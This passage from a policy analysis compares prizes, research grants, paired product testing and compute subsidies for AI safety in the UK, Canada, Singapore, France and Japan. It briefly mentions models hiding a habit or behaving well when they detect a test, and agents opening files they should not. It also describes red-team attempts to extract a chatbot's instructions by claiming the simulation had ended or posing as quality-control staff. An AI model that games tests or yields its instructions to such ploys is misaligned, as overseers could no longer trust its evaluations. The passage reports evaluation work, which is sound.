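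However, success at finding planted habits might not carry over to habits that arise by accident in training. DARPA's contest gives some reason to worry, because teams repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found but, by Zhang and colleagues' count, only 48% of the real ones. The real flaws may just have been harder to repair, but the organiser of an alignment contest would struggle to tell whether its planted habits were too easy.

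Paying teams to remove a habit would be riskier still. A model might learn to suppress the habit only during tests, much as a bad software repair can stop a crash without fixing the flaw. Experts can catch a bad repair by reading it, although Zhang and colleagues needed about a week of one person's work to check each coding agent's output. Nobody can read a model's billions of internal numbers in the same way, so judges would have to rely largely on its behaviour, and a capable model might behave well because it detected the test. Reviewers in Singapore disagreed widely even though they only had to decide whether a model had produced the forbidden material.

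An alignment contest would also need to reward usefulness, or a model that refused every request could win. Amazon took a similar approach in a contest on AI models that write code. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, the scoring balanced security against the ability to produce working code, and human experts helped identify malicious answers. The contest focused on preventing misuse, which is easier to define than alignment.

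The format could therefore suit narrow tools, such as methods for detecting planted habits, if the organiser kept changing the test. For alignment as a whole, a large prize could do harm by drawing researchers away from problems that nobody can score yet, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Customers and regulators might also take the winner's official result as proof that its model was safe.

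## Research grants justified by adoption in the United Kingdom and Canada

A funder can award a grant without first deciding how to judge success, so grants suit alignment research better than contests do. Britain's AI Security Institute opened three grant schemes between October 2024 and July 2025. In Canada, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs a smaller programme for the national AI safety institute. Both governments argued that the research would build trust in AI and so speed up its adoption.

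| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total | £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase | £5 million | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Who could lead | Universities, businesses and other bodies in the UK | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
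| Applications | Over 300 | No figure given | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | No figure given | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | No figure given | 60 |

### From the call to the results

Michelle Donelan announced the first scheme at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It funds research on "systemic" safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI rather than making the models safer. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives the example of fake images. A systemic project might slow their spread on platforms without changing the models that generate them.

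The institute took applications from 15 October to 26 November 2024. It wanted studies of how AI could make society vulnerable over the next two to five years, and tests of possible remedies. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a guide for applicants written before the institute changed its name, required the project's leader to work for an organisation in the UK and allowed foreign partners to receive up to 30% of the money.

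Two public research funders, EPSRC and Innovate UK, ran the review. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the proposals to 82, which an expert panel then assessed for merit and potential impact. The AI Security Institute made the final choice. Based on the figures in its *Strengthening AI resilience*, fewer than one in 15 applicants won a grant.

The guide also allowed for choosing part of the shortlist at random. Lotteries are useful when reviewers can't reliably tell good proposals from very good ones, and they let researchers estimate additionality by comparing winners with losers. But this lottery would only have decided who reached the panel. About a quarter of shortlisted applicants won a grant, so if lottery winners had won grants at the same rate, the average difference between lottery winners and losers would be about a quarter of a grant's true effect. That would be very hard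 to detect with 82 projects.

Grantees had to attend regular meetings, present work in progress and stay in touch with a programme officer. They kept their intellectual property but had to make reasonable efforts to share what they learned and release any software under an open-source licence. These terms were stricter than those of the GENIAC-PRIZE, whose top safety winner made no such commitment.

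The institute wanted tools and knowledge that it and other public bodies could use, but its main measures of success for the first phase were the more modest goals of finding promising directions for larger second-phase grants and building a shared understanding of the field. A project could meet both without reducing any harm. This standard is fair for exploratory work only if somebody funds the larger projects. About £4.5 million should have remained for a second phase, but the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, a web page from mid-2025, lists the 20 projects as under way and doesn't mention one.

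Universities led 17 of the 20 projects. About five study how AI systems choose or behave, for instance whether agents playing games learn to collude without anyone intending it. Most of the rest concern places where people already use AI or soon will, including clinics, courts, telecoms networks, local government and hazardous industrial sites. One team planned to develop ways to investigate and learn from AI accidents. Another planned to study wearable AI devices that sense their surroundings, which could expose the wearer and anyone nearby.

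### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, soon after the institute changed its name. According to My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, its four priorities were safeguards against misuse, human control of AI systems, alignment, and the resilience of society. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the name change put civil society's concerns outside the institute's scope, but the fund's priority on the resilience of society suggests that some of those concerns remained within it.

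The fund also made additionality a condition. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* promises priority to work that would not happen without the grant. This condition is right in principle, but applicants know far more than reviewers about their other options, and all have a reason to claim that their project depends on the grant. The institute could have checked these claims by tracking how many unsuccessful proposals went ahead with other funding.

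The AI Security Institute at first planned to pay grantees only when a project was finished. A grantee with a £200,000 project would have had to cover the whole sum until then. The institute later switched to monthly payments in arrears, so for a one-year project of that size, the amount outstanding is about £17,000 for each month the grantee waits. The change was meant to help smaller organisations in particular, according to the institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*.

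Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to the notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website. Neither the notice nor the institute's pages on the fund give the number of applicants or awards. If the institute spent the full £5 million, it made at least 25 awards. Without a list of projects, taxpayers can't tell whether the institute applied its additionality condition or what the research found.

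### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the much larger Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, two days before the Challenge Fund closed. The project's *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try.

The project offered grants, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital from private investors, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Universities and non-profits would normally receive grants, while companies might receive investment in return for shares. This is partly because of British subsidy law, under which a business that had already received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years could be ineligible for another.

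Venture capital suits alignment work that a company can sell, such as a tool for monitoring agents. The most basic work still depended on the grants because it produces results, such as theorems, that every developer can use for free.

Applicants first sent in a short expression of interest, which research sponsors from the AI Security Institute reviewed for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor. To prevent favouritism, the institute kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the full applications (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

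But the first cut had already removed seven out of eight applicants, and six in ten of the rest won a grant. In the systemic scheme, outside reviewers made the first cut, and about a quarter of applicants survived each stage. The Alignment Project's results therefore depended much more on what the institute's own researchers found promising. This may be sensible in a small field with few qualified reviewers, but it gives less protection to ideas those researchers dislike. Under the published timetable, they also had only about a week after the deadline to draw up the shortlist.

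The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* counts applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners came from eight. The £27 million works out at about £450,000 for each project, more than twice the largest systemic grant. The institute describes three of the winning projects:

- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few aims of its own as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.
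- **Rules and incentives.** The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how to design the rules under which AI systems operate. One of their subjects is memory, because developers can make an AI system forget things deliberately, which an employer cannot do with staff.
- **Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will settle on. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer models.

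Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, but conflicts are hard to avoid entirely in a field this small.

Published results are starting to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges grants from the project and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, so the work can't be credited to public money alone. Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on general text and its final tuning, and some researchers hope to use it to instil good behaviour that carries over to new situations.

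The same difficulty affects the whole fund. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropies. Some of them might have paid for alignment research anyway, and the government's announcements do not give the taxpayer-funded share of the total. But the field had little money before the fund opened. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, more than any other philanthropy. The Alignment Project opened with about $20 million. It is unlikely that all 60 teams would have found the money elsewhere.

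The project may not have a second round, although in February 2026 the UK government promised one for that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. If Maurer and Scotchmer are right about repeat funding, dropping the promised round would weaken current grantees' incentive to do good work.

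### Did trust and adoption shape the choices?

Ministers justified all three schemes in much the same way, as a means of increasing AI adoption. When the systemic grants opened, Peter Kyle said his focus was "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country" and called public trust central to that plan, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. In March 2025 another minister, Feryal Clark, presented the Challenge Fund as a way of "removing barriers to adoption". In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and argued that alignment research tackled it directly.

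The schemes' rules contain few signs that this justification shaped them. Donelan had defined the subject of the systemic grants and fixed their total at £8.5 million before Kyle took office and put adoption first. She had also mentioned productivity, but the scheme's scope hardly changed when Kyle shifted the emphasis to adoption.

The selection criteria do not include whether a project would make people trust AI or use it more. The Alignment Project came closest by asking applicants, under its practical use criterion, to consider what industry and regulators need in order to develop or deploy AI safely. When asked at a webinar how it would make the results accessible to the public, the institute pointed to the same criterion and offered no specific measures, which suggests that public trust was not its main aim.

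The list of systemic projects supports the same conclusion. Reviewers chose studies of how automation affects operators' skills, what could go wrong when local governments adopt AI, and whether AI agents should be used in judicial decisions. Any of these studies could find that people should use AI less. Several entrants to the GENIAC-PRIZE, by contrast, presented wider use of AI as a benefit of their safety work.

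The topics then moved away from everyday use while the justification stayed the same:

| | Systemic grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| What the research tries to change | Workplaces, public services, infrastructure and the rules around them | AI systems and the way developers train and control them |
| Typical fields | Health, law, engineering, social science, computer science | Mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science, computer science |
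| Who could use a good result first | Hospitals, regulators, employers | Developers of advanced models |
| Likely effect on adoption | Fairly direct, in either direction | Slow and indirect |

A good study of how to supervise a language model might well make a hospital manager more willing to buy one. It is much harder to see how a new optimiser would affect that decision within one government's term. The argument about trust therefore fits the systemic grants reasonably well and the Alignment Project badly, yet ministers used it at least as strongly for the Alignment Project. Most likely, the argument helped ministers defend the spending but had little influence on which projects were funded. It may still have affected the size of the budget.

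### Canada's programme

The Canadian government launched its research programme in 2024 with a C$27 million contribution to CIFAR. It made a more specific version of the same argument, citing studies showing that a lack of confidence in AI safety was stopping many Canadian businesses from adopting the technology. The federal spending record, *Grants and Contributions*, lists expected results such as useful knowledge for policymakers, trained researchers, and collaboration between universities, companies and the public sector, none of which requires any business to adopt AI.

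CIFAR's first AI safety Catalyst Grants gave ten projects C$100,000 each for one year, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers per project, according to Brooks (2025) in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. In November 2025, CIFAR added two larger teams, with C$700,000 each over two years. One is working on AI safety in the legal system and the other on linguistic inequality, according to the University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety* (2025). These 12 awards add up to the C$2.4 million that Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, gives as the programme's total for 2025, so that total includes money the two teams will spend later.

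In February 2026, CIFAR (2026) committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project. Four Canadian researchers received grants through it, two of them at Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta. Each project gets C$165,000 for a year, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's average award, plus help with compute and a possible second year. In March, CIFAR gave a little over C$1 million to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities, Davidson (2026) reports in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

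By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had committed about C$4.4 million, or 16% of the federal contribution, to 24 projects. Starting slowly lets a funder learn from its first grants before making bigger ones, but it also meant that Canadian businesses waiting for reassurance had seen very little research by then.

*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (November 2026), one of the results, is about how to check whether an AI agent meets several requirements written in ordinary language while it is working. A company that wants to use agents but worries about losing control of them could clearly use such a method, so the adoption argument looks sound here. But the paper's acknowledgements list many supporters besides the safety programme, including Canada's science research council, its signals intelligence agency, the province of Ontario and corporate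 sponsors of an AI institute. It is therefore unclear whether a C$100,000 grant made the work possible or made little difference.

Canadian AI policy has since put more weight on growth. When Canada joined the Alignment Project in July 2025, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, spoke of investing in "scale, infrastructure, and adoption" so that progress would be matched by responsibility. The safety programme kept making awards under Solomon and moved into alignment research after that speech. As of 21 May 2026, the government had not announced its updated national AI strategy, according to The Logic (2026). That day CIFAR allocated the last C$24 million of a separate scheme to recruit and retain leading AI researchers. This was more than five times what the safety programme had awarded by March.

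### Grants compared with prizes

The clearest advantage of grants in these cases is that they funded alignment research, which NEDO's safety prizes did not. The Alignment Project spent more than 20 times NEDO's whole safety pool on alignment and closely related work on control. Silverstein and Ganguli could not have shown judges a working product after seven months, because they did not yet know whether their method would work at a useful scale.

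Prizes favour entrants with cash, but grants have barriers too. Lead applicants to the Alignment Project needed an employment contract, which excluded most PhD students. The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months, and at the webinar a researcher pointed out that hiring could use up much of a short grant. The institute replied that applicants could build hiring time into their plans. Even so, short grants favour teams that already have staff, because they can much more easily start within two weeks of signing, as the institute preferred.

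Unsuccessful applicants also lose the time they spent applying. If each of the 740 or so who failed to win an Alignment Project grant spent one working week on the application, the total was about 16 years of work for one person. Entering a prize contest takes much more work, since every entrant to NEDO's final had to build a working product. But contestants who lose may still find a buyer for their product, while a rejected proposal usually has no other use.

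The main argument against grants is that the state pays before it knows the results. The institute limited this risk by paying monthly and only after grantees reported on agreed milestones. If a one-year, £450,000 project failed after four months, the institute would have paid about £150,000, whereas under a prize it would have paid nothing. It could ask for some of the money back if the researchers had no good reason for stopping.

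Milestones are more useful for spotting teams that aren't working than for spotting research that has failed. A team can deliver every paper and piece of code it promised and still learn nothing that makes AI safer. The institute's *How to apply* requires a final report, which staff check against the agreed outcomes, but does not commit the institute to publishing it. Researchers who know that staff will check their work against a plan may also choose one they are sure to complete, which would defeat the purpose of funding uncertain work.

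On paper, the systemic scheme dealt with this problem better. It would use small first grants to find out which ideas deserved larger ones, much as DARPA paid its semifinal winners before the final, so it would award most of the money based on evidence. This works only if the later rounds take place.

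## Testing deployed products in Singapore and France

Singapore has tried paired testing, which starts with products that people already use, whereas research grants can support ideas that are years away from any product. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matches deployers with testers and publishes what they learn about testing.

The foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and reported on it three months later. It argued that most AI testing covers foundation models, whereas a hospital or bank needs the whole application to be reliable. An application connects a model to other software and to the organisation's own documents, so more can go wrong. The foundation hoped better testing would help organisations adopt AI. It also wanted to build up a market for outside testers, an aim IMDA set out at the launch.

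### Seventeen products and sixteen testers

The pilot involved 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation (2025). About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Britain, France and the United States. The deployers came from ten industries, including banking, healthcare and software. Nine products were in full use, seven were in limited release, and one was still being prepared for launch. Five of the products served the public, and 12 had a person checking the output.

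The foundation required an outside tester to run technical tests on the application itself. Reviewing the deployer's paperwork or testing only the underlying model was not enough. The foundation matched some deployers with testers, while others found each other. At least some testers seem to have worked for free. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, which sets out the terms of the scheme that followed, warns deployers that a specialist who has already tested something for free may want to be paid next time.

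Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours. At 100 hours each, 17 tests would take about one person's working year, so this way of learning about testing takes very little labour.

Each deployer chose which risks mattered most. Fifteen gave priority to inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent output. Nine were concerned about breaking rules specific to their industry and nine about harmful content, but only five about bias and three about security. The testers then had to turn each worry into something they could measure, as in these examples from the foundation's report:

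| Product | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Bias | Impact ratios by sex and race |
| Standard Chartered's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Rate of invented or contradictory statements, and similarity of drafts from the same inputs |
| Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers | Refusing reasonable questions | Share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered |
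| Synapxe's public health chatbot | Harmful advice | Points for how well it blocked requests outside its policy |

An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data. Standard benchmarks rarely helped, except in testing for harmful content, because no public dataset contains questions about a particular bank's internal rules. Testers mostly wrote their own questions, adapted old records or used a language model to generate realistic cases. People and language models each judged the answers in at least 13 of the 17 cases. Testers often used both, because people are too slow to read thousands of answers and a model's verdicts need checking.

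### From a risk to a repair

The clearest published example comes from the sandbox that succeeded the pilot. A medical school at Nanyang Technological University uses a voice chatbot that plays a patient, so students can practise asking questions. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the chatbot in English and Chinese.

The school's first worry was that students would learn from a chatbot patient that made things up. Knovel's testers therefore played a doctor who made false suggestions, such as that the patient took vitamins, to see whether the chatbot would agree. They also checked whether its answers changed during a conversation, for example from having quit smoking 15 years ago to having quit 20 years ago.

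Another worry was that students would trick the chatbot into revealing its instructions, so testers told it that the simulation was over, or claimed to be quality-control staff who needed to see the instructions. To test for bias, they asked the same 29 clinical questions in three separate sessions and varied their tone from warm to neutral to curt.

The school then updated the chatbot, and Knovel tested it again. The updates had made it better at resisting attempts to override its instructions but less stable in handling the two languages. Without the second round of tests, the school might have released the new version without noticing this fault. The chatbot also reacted in the same way to a kind doctor and a rude one, which is a serious limitation in a tool meant to teach empathy.

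The bias test didn't match the risk the school had named, which was that the chatbot would understand some accents and ways of speaking less well than others. Testers changed their tone, but they still had the same accents. The foundation's account gives no scores and doesn't explain what the school changed, so another medical school could copy the tests but wouldn't know how to make the same fixes.

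The school spent about a week on the exercise. Knovel spent 30 days because its staff did many of the tests by hand. A small organisation would find it hard to pay commercial rates for this much work.

### What the testers learned

The most useful lesson is to test the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Changi General Hospital had built a tool that reads reports on bowel examinations and recommends when each patient should return. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the consultancy SoftServe first checked whether the tool had correctly extracted eight key facts, such as the number of growths. It then used ordinary software to work out what the medical guidelines recommend for a patient with those facts.

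Sometimes the tool made the right recommendation from wrong facts. This can happen when several facts each justify the same recommendation, so an error in one doesn't change it. A similar error could lead to the wrong recommendation for another patient, and testing only the final recommendation would have missed the problem.

Testers also found that the design of an application can matter more than the choice of model. The testing firm Advai attacked CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks suspicious messages for the public. AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) reports that the service resisted many kinds of attack, and credits features such as separate reviews of inputs and outputs. Standard benchmarks were poor predictors of this resistance. Another tester, Resaro, found that the same model could pass or fail hallucination tests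 depending on the application around it.

The testers made less progress on deciding what counts as a pass. At Changi Airport, the French firm PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts and measured how many steps it took to get a harmful answer. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) acknowledges that there is no accepted threshold for such a chatbot. The airport therefore interpreted the results by its own standards, and another airport could reach the opposite conclusion from the same results.

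Most of the other tests were much smaller, with a few hundred cases each. If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests reveal it is:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in 300 tests. In a guest column in the pilot report, a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI underestimates how many prompts are needed to catch a one-in-10,000 fault with 99.99% confidence, putting the number at about 10,000. That many prompts would catch the fault only 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. Skilled attackers can do better than random testing because they aim at likely weaknesses, but their results give a worse estimate of how often ordinary users will meet a fault.

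The hospital tool's makers hoped that doctors would eventually not need to check every summary, but SoftServe had only about 100 reports to test it on. Even a perfect result on 100 reports would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. SoftServe suggested using 1,000 reports to predict accuracy in real use, and a perfect result on those would lower the maximum to 0.3%.

### The sandbox and the market for testers

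The AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Deployers and testers apply, the foundation introduces them, and each deployer picks a tester after what the foundation calls "commercial discussions". Each pair has three months to finish the tests and write a case study. The foundation accepts only projects that add something new to its knowledge. This is a sensible condition for public support, but it may exclude a small firm with an ordinary chatbot that badly needs testing.

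The foundation charges nothing for introductions. In 2025 it was working towards paying deployers part of the tester's fee, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. The state therefore mainly organises the scheme, while deployers and testers bear most of the cost.

By May 2026 the foundation had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation (2026). This total appears to include the pilot, because the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The sandbox had thus added 13 in about ten months, and three testers (AIDX, Knovel and Vulcan) carried out eight of them. Three deployers from the pilot came back with another product, which suggests they found the first test worthwhile. The number of deployers who paid the full price would be better evidence of a real market, but the foundation's totals don't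 separate paid tests from free ones.

The test methods have spread more easily than the market has grown. The foundation contributed lessons from the pilot to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide that any company can use without joining the sandbox. According to the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia, Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, to make results easier to reproduce and compare. That would help with the airport's problem, although there would still need to be agreement on a pass mark.

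The pilot provided less information about AI agents, since only three of its products used a model to direct a series of actions. On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched a separate kit for testing agents, after reports of agents behaving in unintended ways. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. A tester who only reads an agent's answers, as one might with a chatbot, could miss that the agent opened files it should not have.

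### What the tests miss

The sandbox excludes tests of foundation models. A tester can show that an airport chatbot refuses to discuss weapons, but not whether the underlying model could help somebody build one through another product. Such a test also can't show whether a model would deceive its developers if it had more freedom, because a well-designed chatbot gives the model very little. Risks that appear only in the most capable models therefore need testers with direct access to those models, such as staff at an AI safety institute. The sandbox funds work on reliability and security against outside attack, but almost no alignment research.

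The results are confidential, so nobody outside each pair knows how many products failed. IMDA and the foundation didn't ask to see them in the pilot, and sandbox participants can exclude other regulators altogether. Three of the pilot's 17 deployers did not let the foundation publish their names. In one published case, AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) calls the chart of results "disguised", so readers can see that the application was safer than its underlying model but can't rely on the size of the difference.

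There are good reasons for secrecy. Few banks would volunteer for a test if a bad result would appear in the newspapers, and details of an application's design can help attackers. But the foundation could collect the results in confidence and publish totals, such as how many products had a serious fault and how many deployers fixed it. Without those totals, it can show that companies learned how to test, but not that testing made their products safer.

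### France's consortium for critical systems

France's approach cost more and began before chatbots were common. From 2021 to 2024 the state backed Confiance.ai, a consortium with a budget of about €45 million that developed methods for using AI in critical systems, such as aircraft and cars, where a mistake can kill people.

Nine of its 13 founding members were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were the research organisations CEA and Inria and the technology institutes SystemX and Saint Exupéry. SystemX led the work. Startups and university laboratories joined later, bringing the total to around 50 partners.

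Companies brought industrial problems to the consortium and worked on them with researchers, rather than hiring a tester for a finished product. Renault, for example, contributed the task of checking welds from photographs. The partners built tools to assess training data, measure how altered inputs affect a model, explain its decisions and detect when its outputs are uncertain. They also wrote a method for using such tools throughout a system's life, from its first specification to monitoring in service.

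When the funding ended, the method and a catalogue of tools remained available online, and a new European Trustworthy AI Association took over maintaining and promoting them. They fared better than the systems from the DARPA contest, which depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. Member companies could also keep applying what they had built to their own engineering. But software needs constant updates, and the association has to persuade its members to pay for work that the state used to support.

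The French method allows much deeper research than a three-month test and lets engineers from competing companies examine the same problem. Its weakness is that companies help write the methods that others will later use to judge their products. In aviation, the damage is limited because a separate safety authority must still approve the aircraft, but most generative AI products face no comparable check.

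### How far the older methods carry over

Much of the French work concerned models that sort images or predict numbers. One common test for such a model asks whether small changes to an input can change its answer. If f(x) is the model's answer for a photograph x, engineers try to prove that:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

For a photograph of a weld, ε might be a slight change in the brightness of each pixel, which shouldn't change whether the system judges the weld good or bad. Sentences have no equally natural measure of distance. Adding "not" is a small change that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. A chatbot can also give many correct answers, so requiring the same one every time would be pointless. Large language models are also far too big for most proof methods that work on small image classifiers.

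Engineers also like to specify the conditions in which a system should work, such as daylight and dry roads, and then detect when those conditions no longer hold. This is hard for a chatbot that accepts anything a person can type. Advai, for example, struggled to define a normal input for CheckMate because people could send it almost any message or image.

The older methods carry over best when an application limits what the model can do. CheckMate gives each message one of a fixed set of labels, so Advai could count wrong labels much as it would with an older classifier. SoftServe could check the hospital tool with simple rules because it had reduced each report to eight facts. A company can therefore make strong evidence of safety easier to get by narrowing the model's task. A company selling a general assistant can't do this, because its customers are paying for a product that can do almost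 anything.

Testers can also keep the habit of writing down what a system is for, what could go wrong and what evidence would show that it is safe, since this doesn't depend on the kind of model. Singapore's testers had to reinvent some of this practice, and deciding what to test left them little time to run the tests.

### Who chooses the tester

In the sandbox, the deployer chooses the tester, usually pays any fee and decides which risks matter. The tester hopes to sell the deployer more work. This gives the tester a reason to avoid difficult questions or understate the problems it finds.

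Suppose the client's future business is worth V to the tester, and a harsh report would reduce the chance of getting it by q. If the tester hides a serious fault, there is a chance d that somebody finds out, and the tester loses R in reputation. On money alone, honesty pays only if:

q·V < d·R

If V is $200,000, q is 30% and R is $1 million, the chance of discovery must be above 6%. Confidential results keep that chance low. But a deployer that wants to find faults before its customers do will value a harsh report, which makes q small or even negative. The conflict is probably worst when the deployer wants a result to show buyers. Five of the pilot's 17 products came from companies that planned to sell them to other businesses.

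A deployer that doesn't ask anyone to hide anything can still influence the result by supplying the test questions. Fourtitude, which built the disguised chatbot for companies and public agencies in Malaysia, supplied the 68 questions from which its tester, AIDX, generated 680 attacks covering racial, religious and other sensitive subjects. This made the test more relevant, because Fourtitude knew Malaysian culture better than AIDX did, but it also made AIDX less likely to find problems Fourtitude hadn't thought of.

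Testers use the results to advertise too. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* describes its work for Tookitaki, one of the five companies. It says the test was independent and confirmed that Tookitaki's controls were "airtight", and it quotes Tookitaki's chief executive praising Resaro. No test can show that controls are airtight. Resaro may have done excellent work, but its account contains no scores, so a buyer can't tell from it how close the controls came.

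Singapore's main remedy is to accredit testers. According to EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, businesses struggle to identify good testers because nobody has clearly defined what makes a testing firm qualified. The government announced the accreditation programme in May 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), a report on IMDA's October announcements, also covers it. Accreditation lasts 12 months and is free for testers. It could raise R because a dishonest tester could lose a valuable status.

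However, the criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, cover technical skill, track record, finances, capacity and a commitment to do business in Singapore. None requires testers to be independent of their clients, so the criteria screen for incompetence much better than for conflicts of interest.

Other schemes address independence directly. The Indian accreditation board NABCB (2026) uses a checklist, based on the international standard ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. A certifier must manage conflicts of interest and keep commercial pressure from affecting its judgement. Britain's planned profession of assurance specialists would have a voluntary code of ethics, which a consortium will write under DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The accountants' body ICAEW welcomed the attention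 to independence and compared it with its own code. A professional code may not be enough to secure independence, since Enron's auditors also had one.

Under all these remedies, the client still pays. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit, distinguishes assessors who work under contract to a developer or deployer from independent ones, such as universities and civil society groups. Independent assessors have less reason to please the company, but they need its permission to test anything that isn't public, and somebody else has to fund them.

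Singapore's planned subsidy would make testing cheaper but no more independent, because it goes to the deployer, who then hires the tester. The foundation could instead assign testers at random from its accredited list and pay them itself. This would cost little at the sandbox's pace of about 13 tests in ten months. Some companies would refuse a tester they had not chosen, so the foundation might have to offer both options and state in each case study which one the company took.

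## Subsidised computing and national models

A government that pays to train a model can demand a safety test before it makes the next payment, which gives it much more power over the model than a tester hired by a bank whose chatbot runs on it. Training also receives most of the public money. Japan's GENIAC programme began by subsidising compute for many developers, and Japan and South Korea have since committed much larger sums to a few national models.

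### GENIAC's four rounds

METI's support moved from teaching companies to build models towards getting them used. The dates and terms below come from Tsuruoka's slides, METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) and the ministry's compute terms for the fourth round.

| Round | Development period | Main aim | Eligible costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | Basic skills in building language models, with know-how shared publicly | Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure fees |
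| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | Specialised and efficient models for practical use | Compute from any provider, and data preparation |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | As in round 2, with trials alongside users encouraged | As in round 2 |
| 4 | Six months, planned from late July 2026 | Models with a clear route into use | Compute for training, for tools built around the model, and for free trials by outside users |

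More than 300 people gained experience of model development in the first round. In the fourth round, METI and NEDO chose 16 projects. Applicants had to find their own compute supplier and agree a price before applying, and they could not buy compute from universities or public research institutes. They could train a model from scratch, further train an existing Japanese or foreign model, or adapt a Japanese model to a narrower task.

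The fourth-round compute terms don't require a safety test, but they give applicants credit in the judging for letting outside users try the model, because this makes the route to adoption clearer. The subsidy also covers trials inside the company, so a developer could presumably use some of it to look for dangerous faults, but would earn no credit in the judging for this. A safety test would be especially useful for projects that start from someone else's model, since further training can weaken the original developer's safeguards.

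Some recipients needed such tests more than others. NEDO's *実施予定先一覧* ("List of planned recipients"), from July 2025, includes a model to support surgeons and another to write control programs for industrial machines. An error in either model's output could injure someone. Medical and industrial regulators may catch such errors before anyone uses the products, but their checks are separate from the subsidy.

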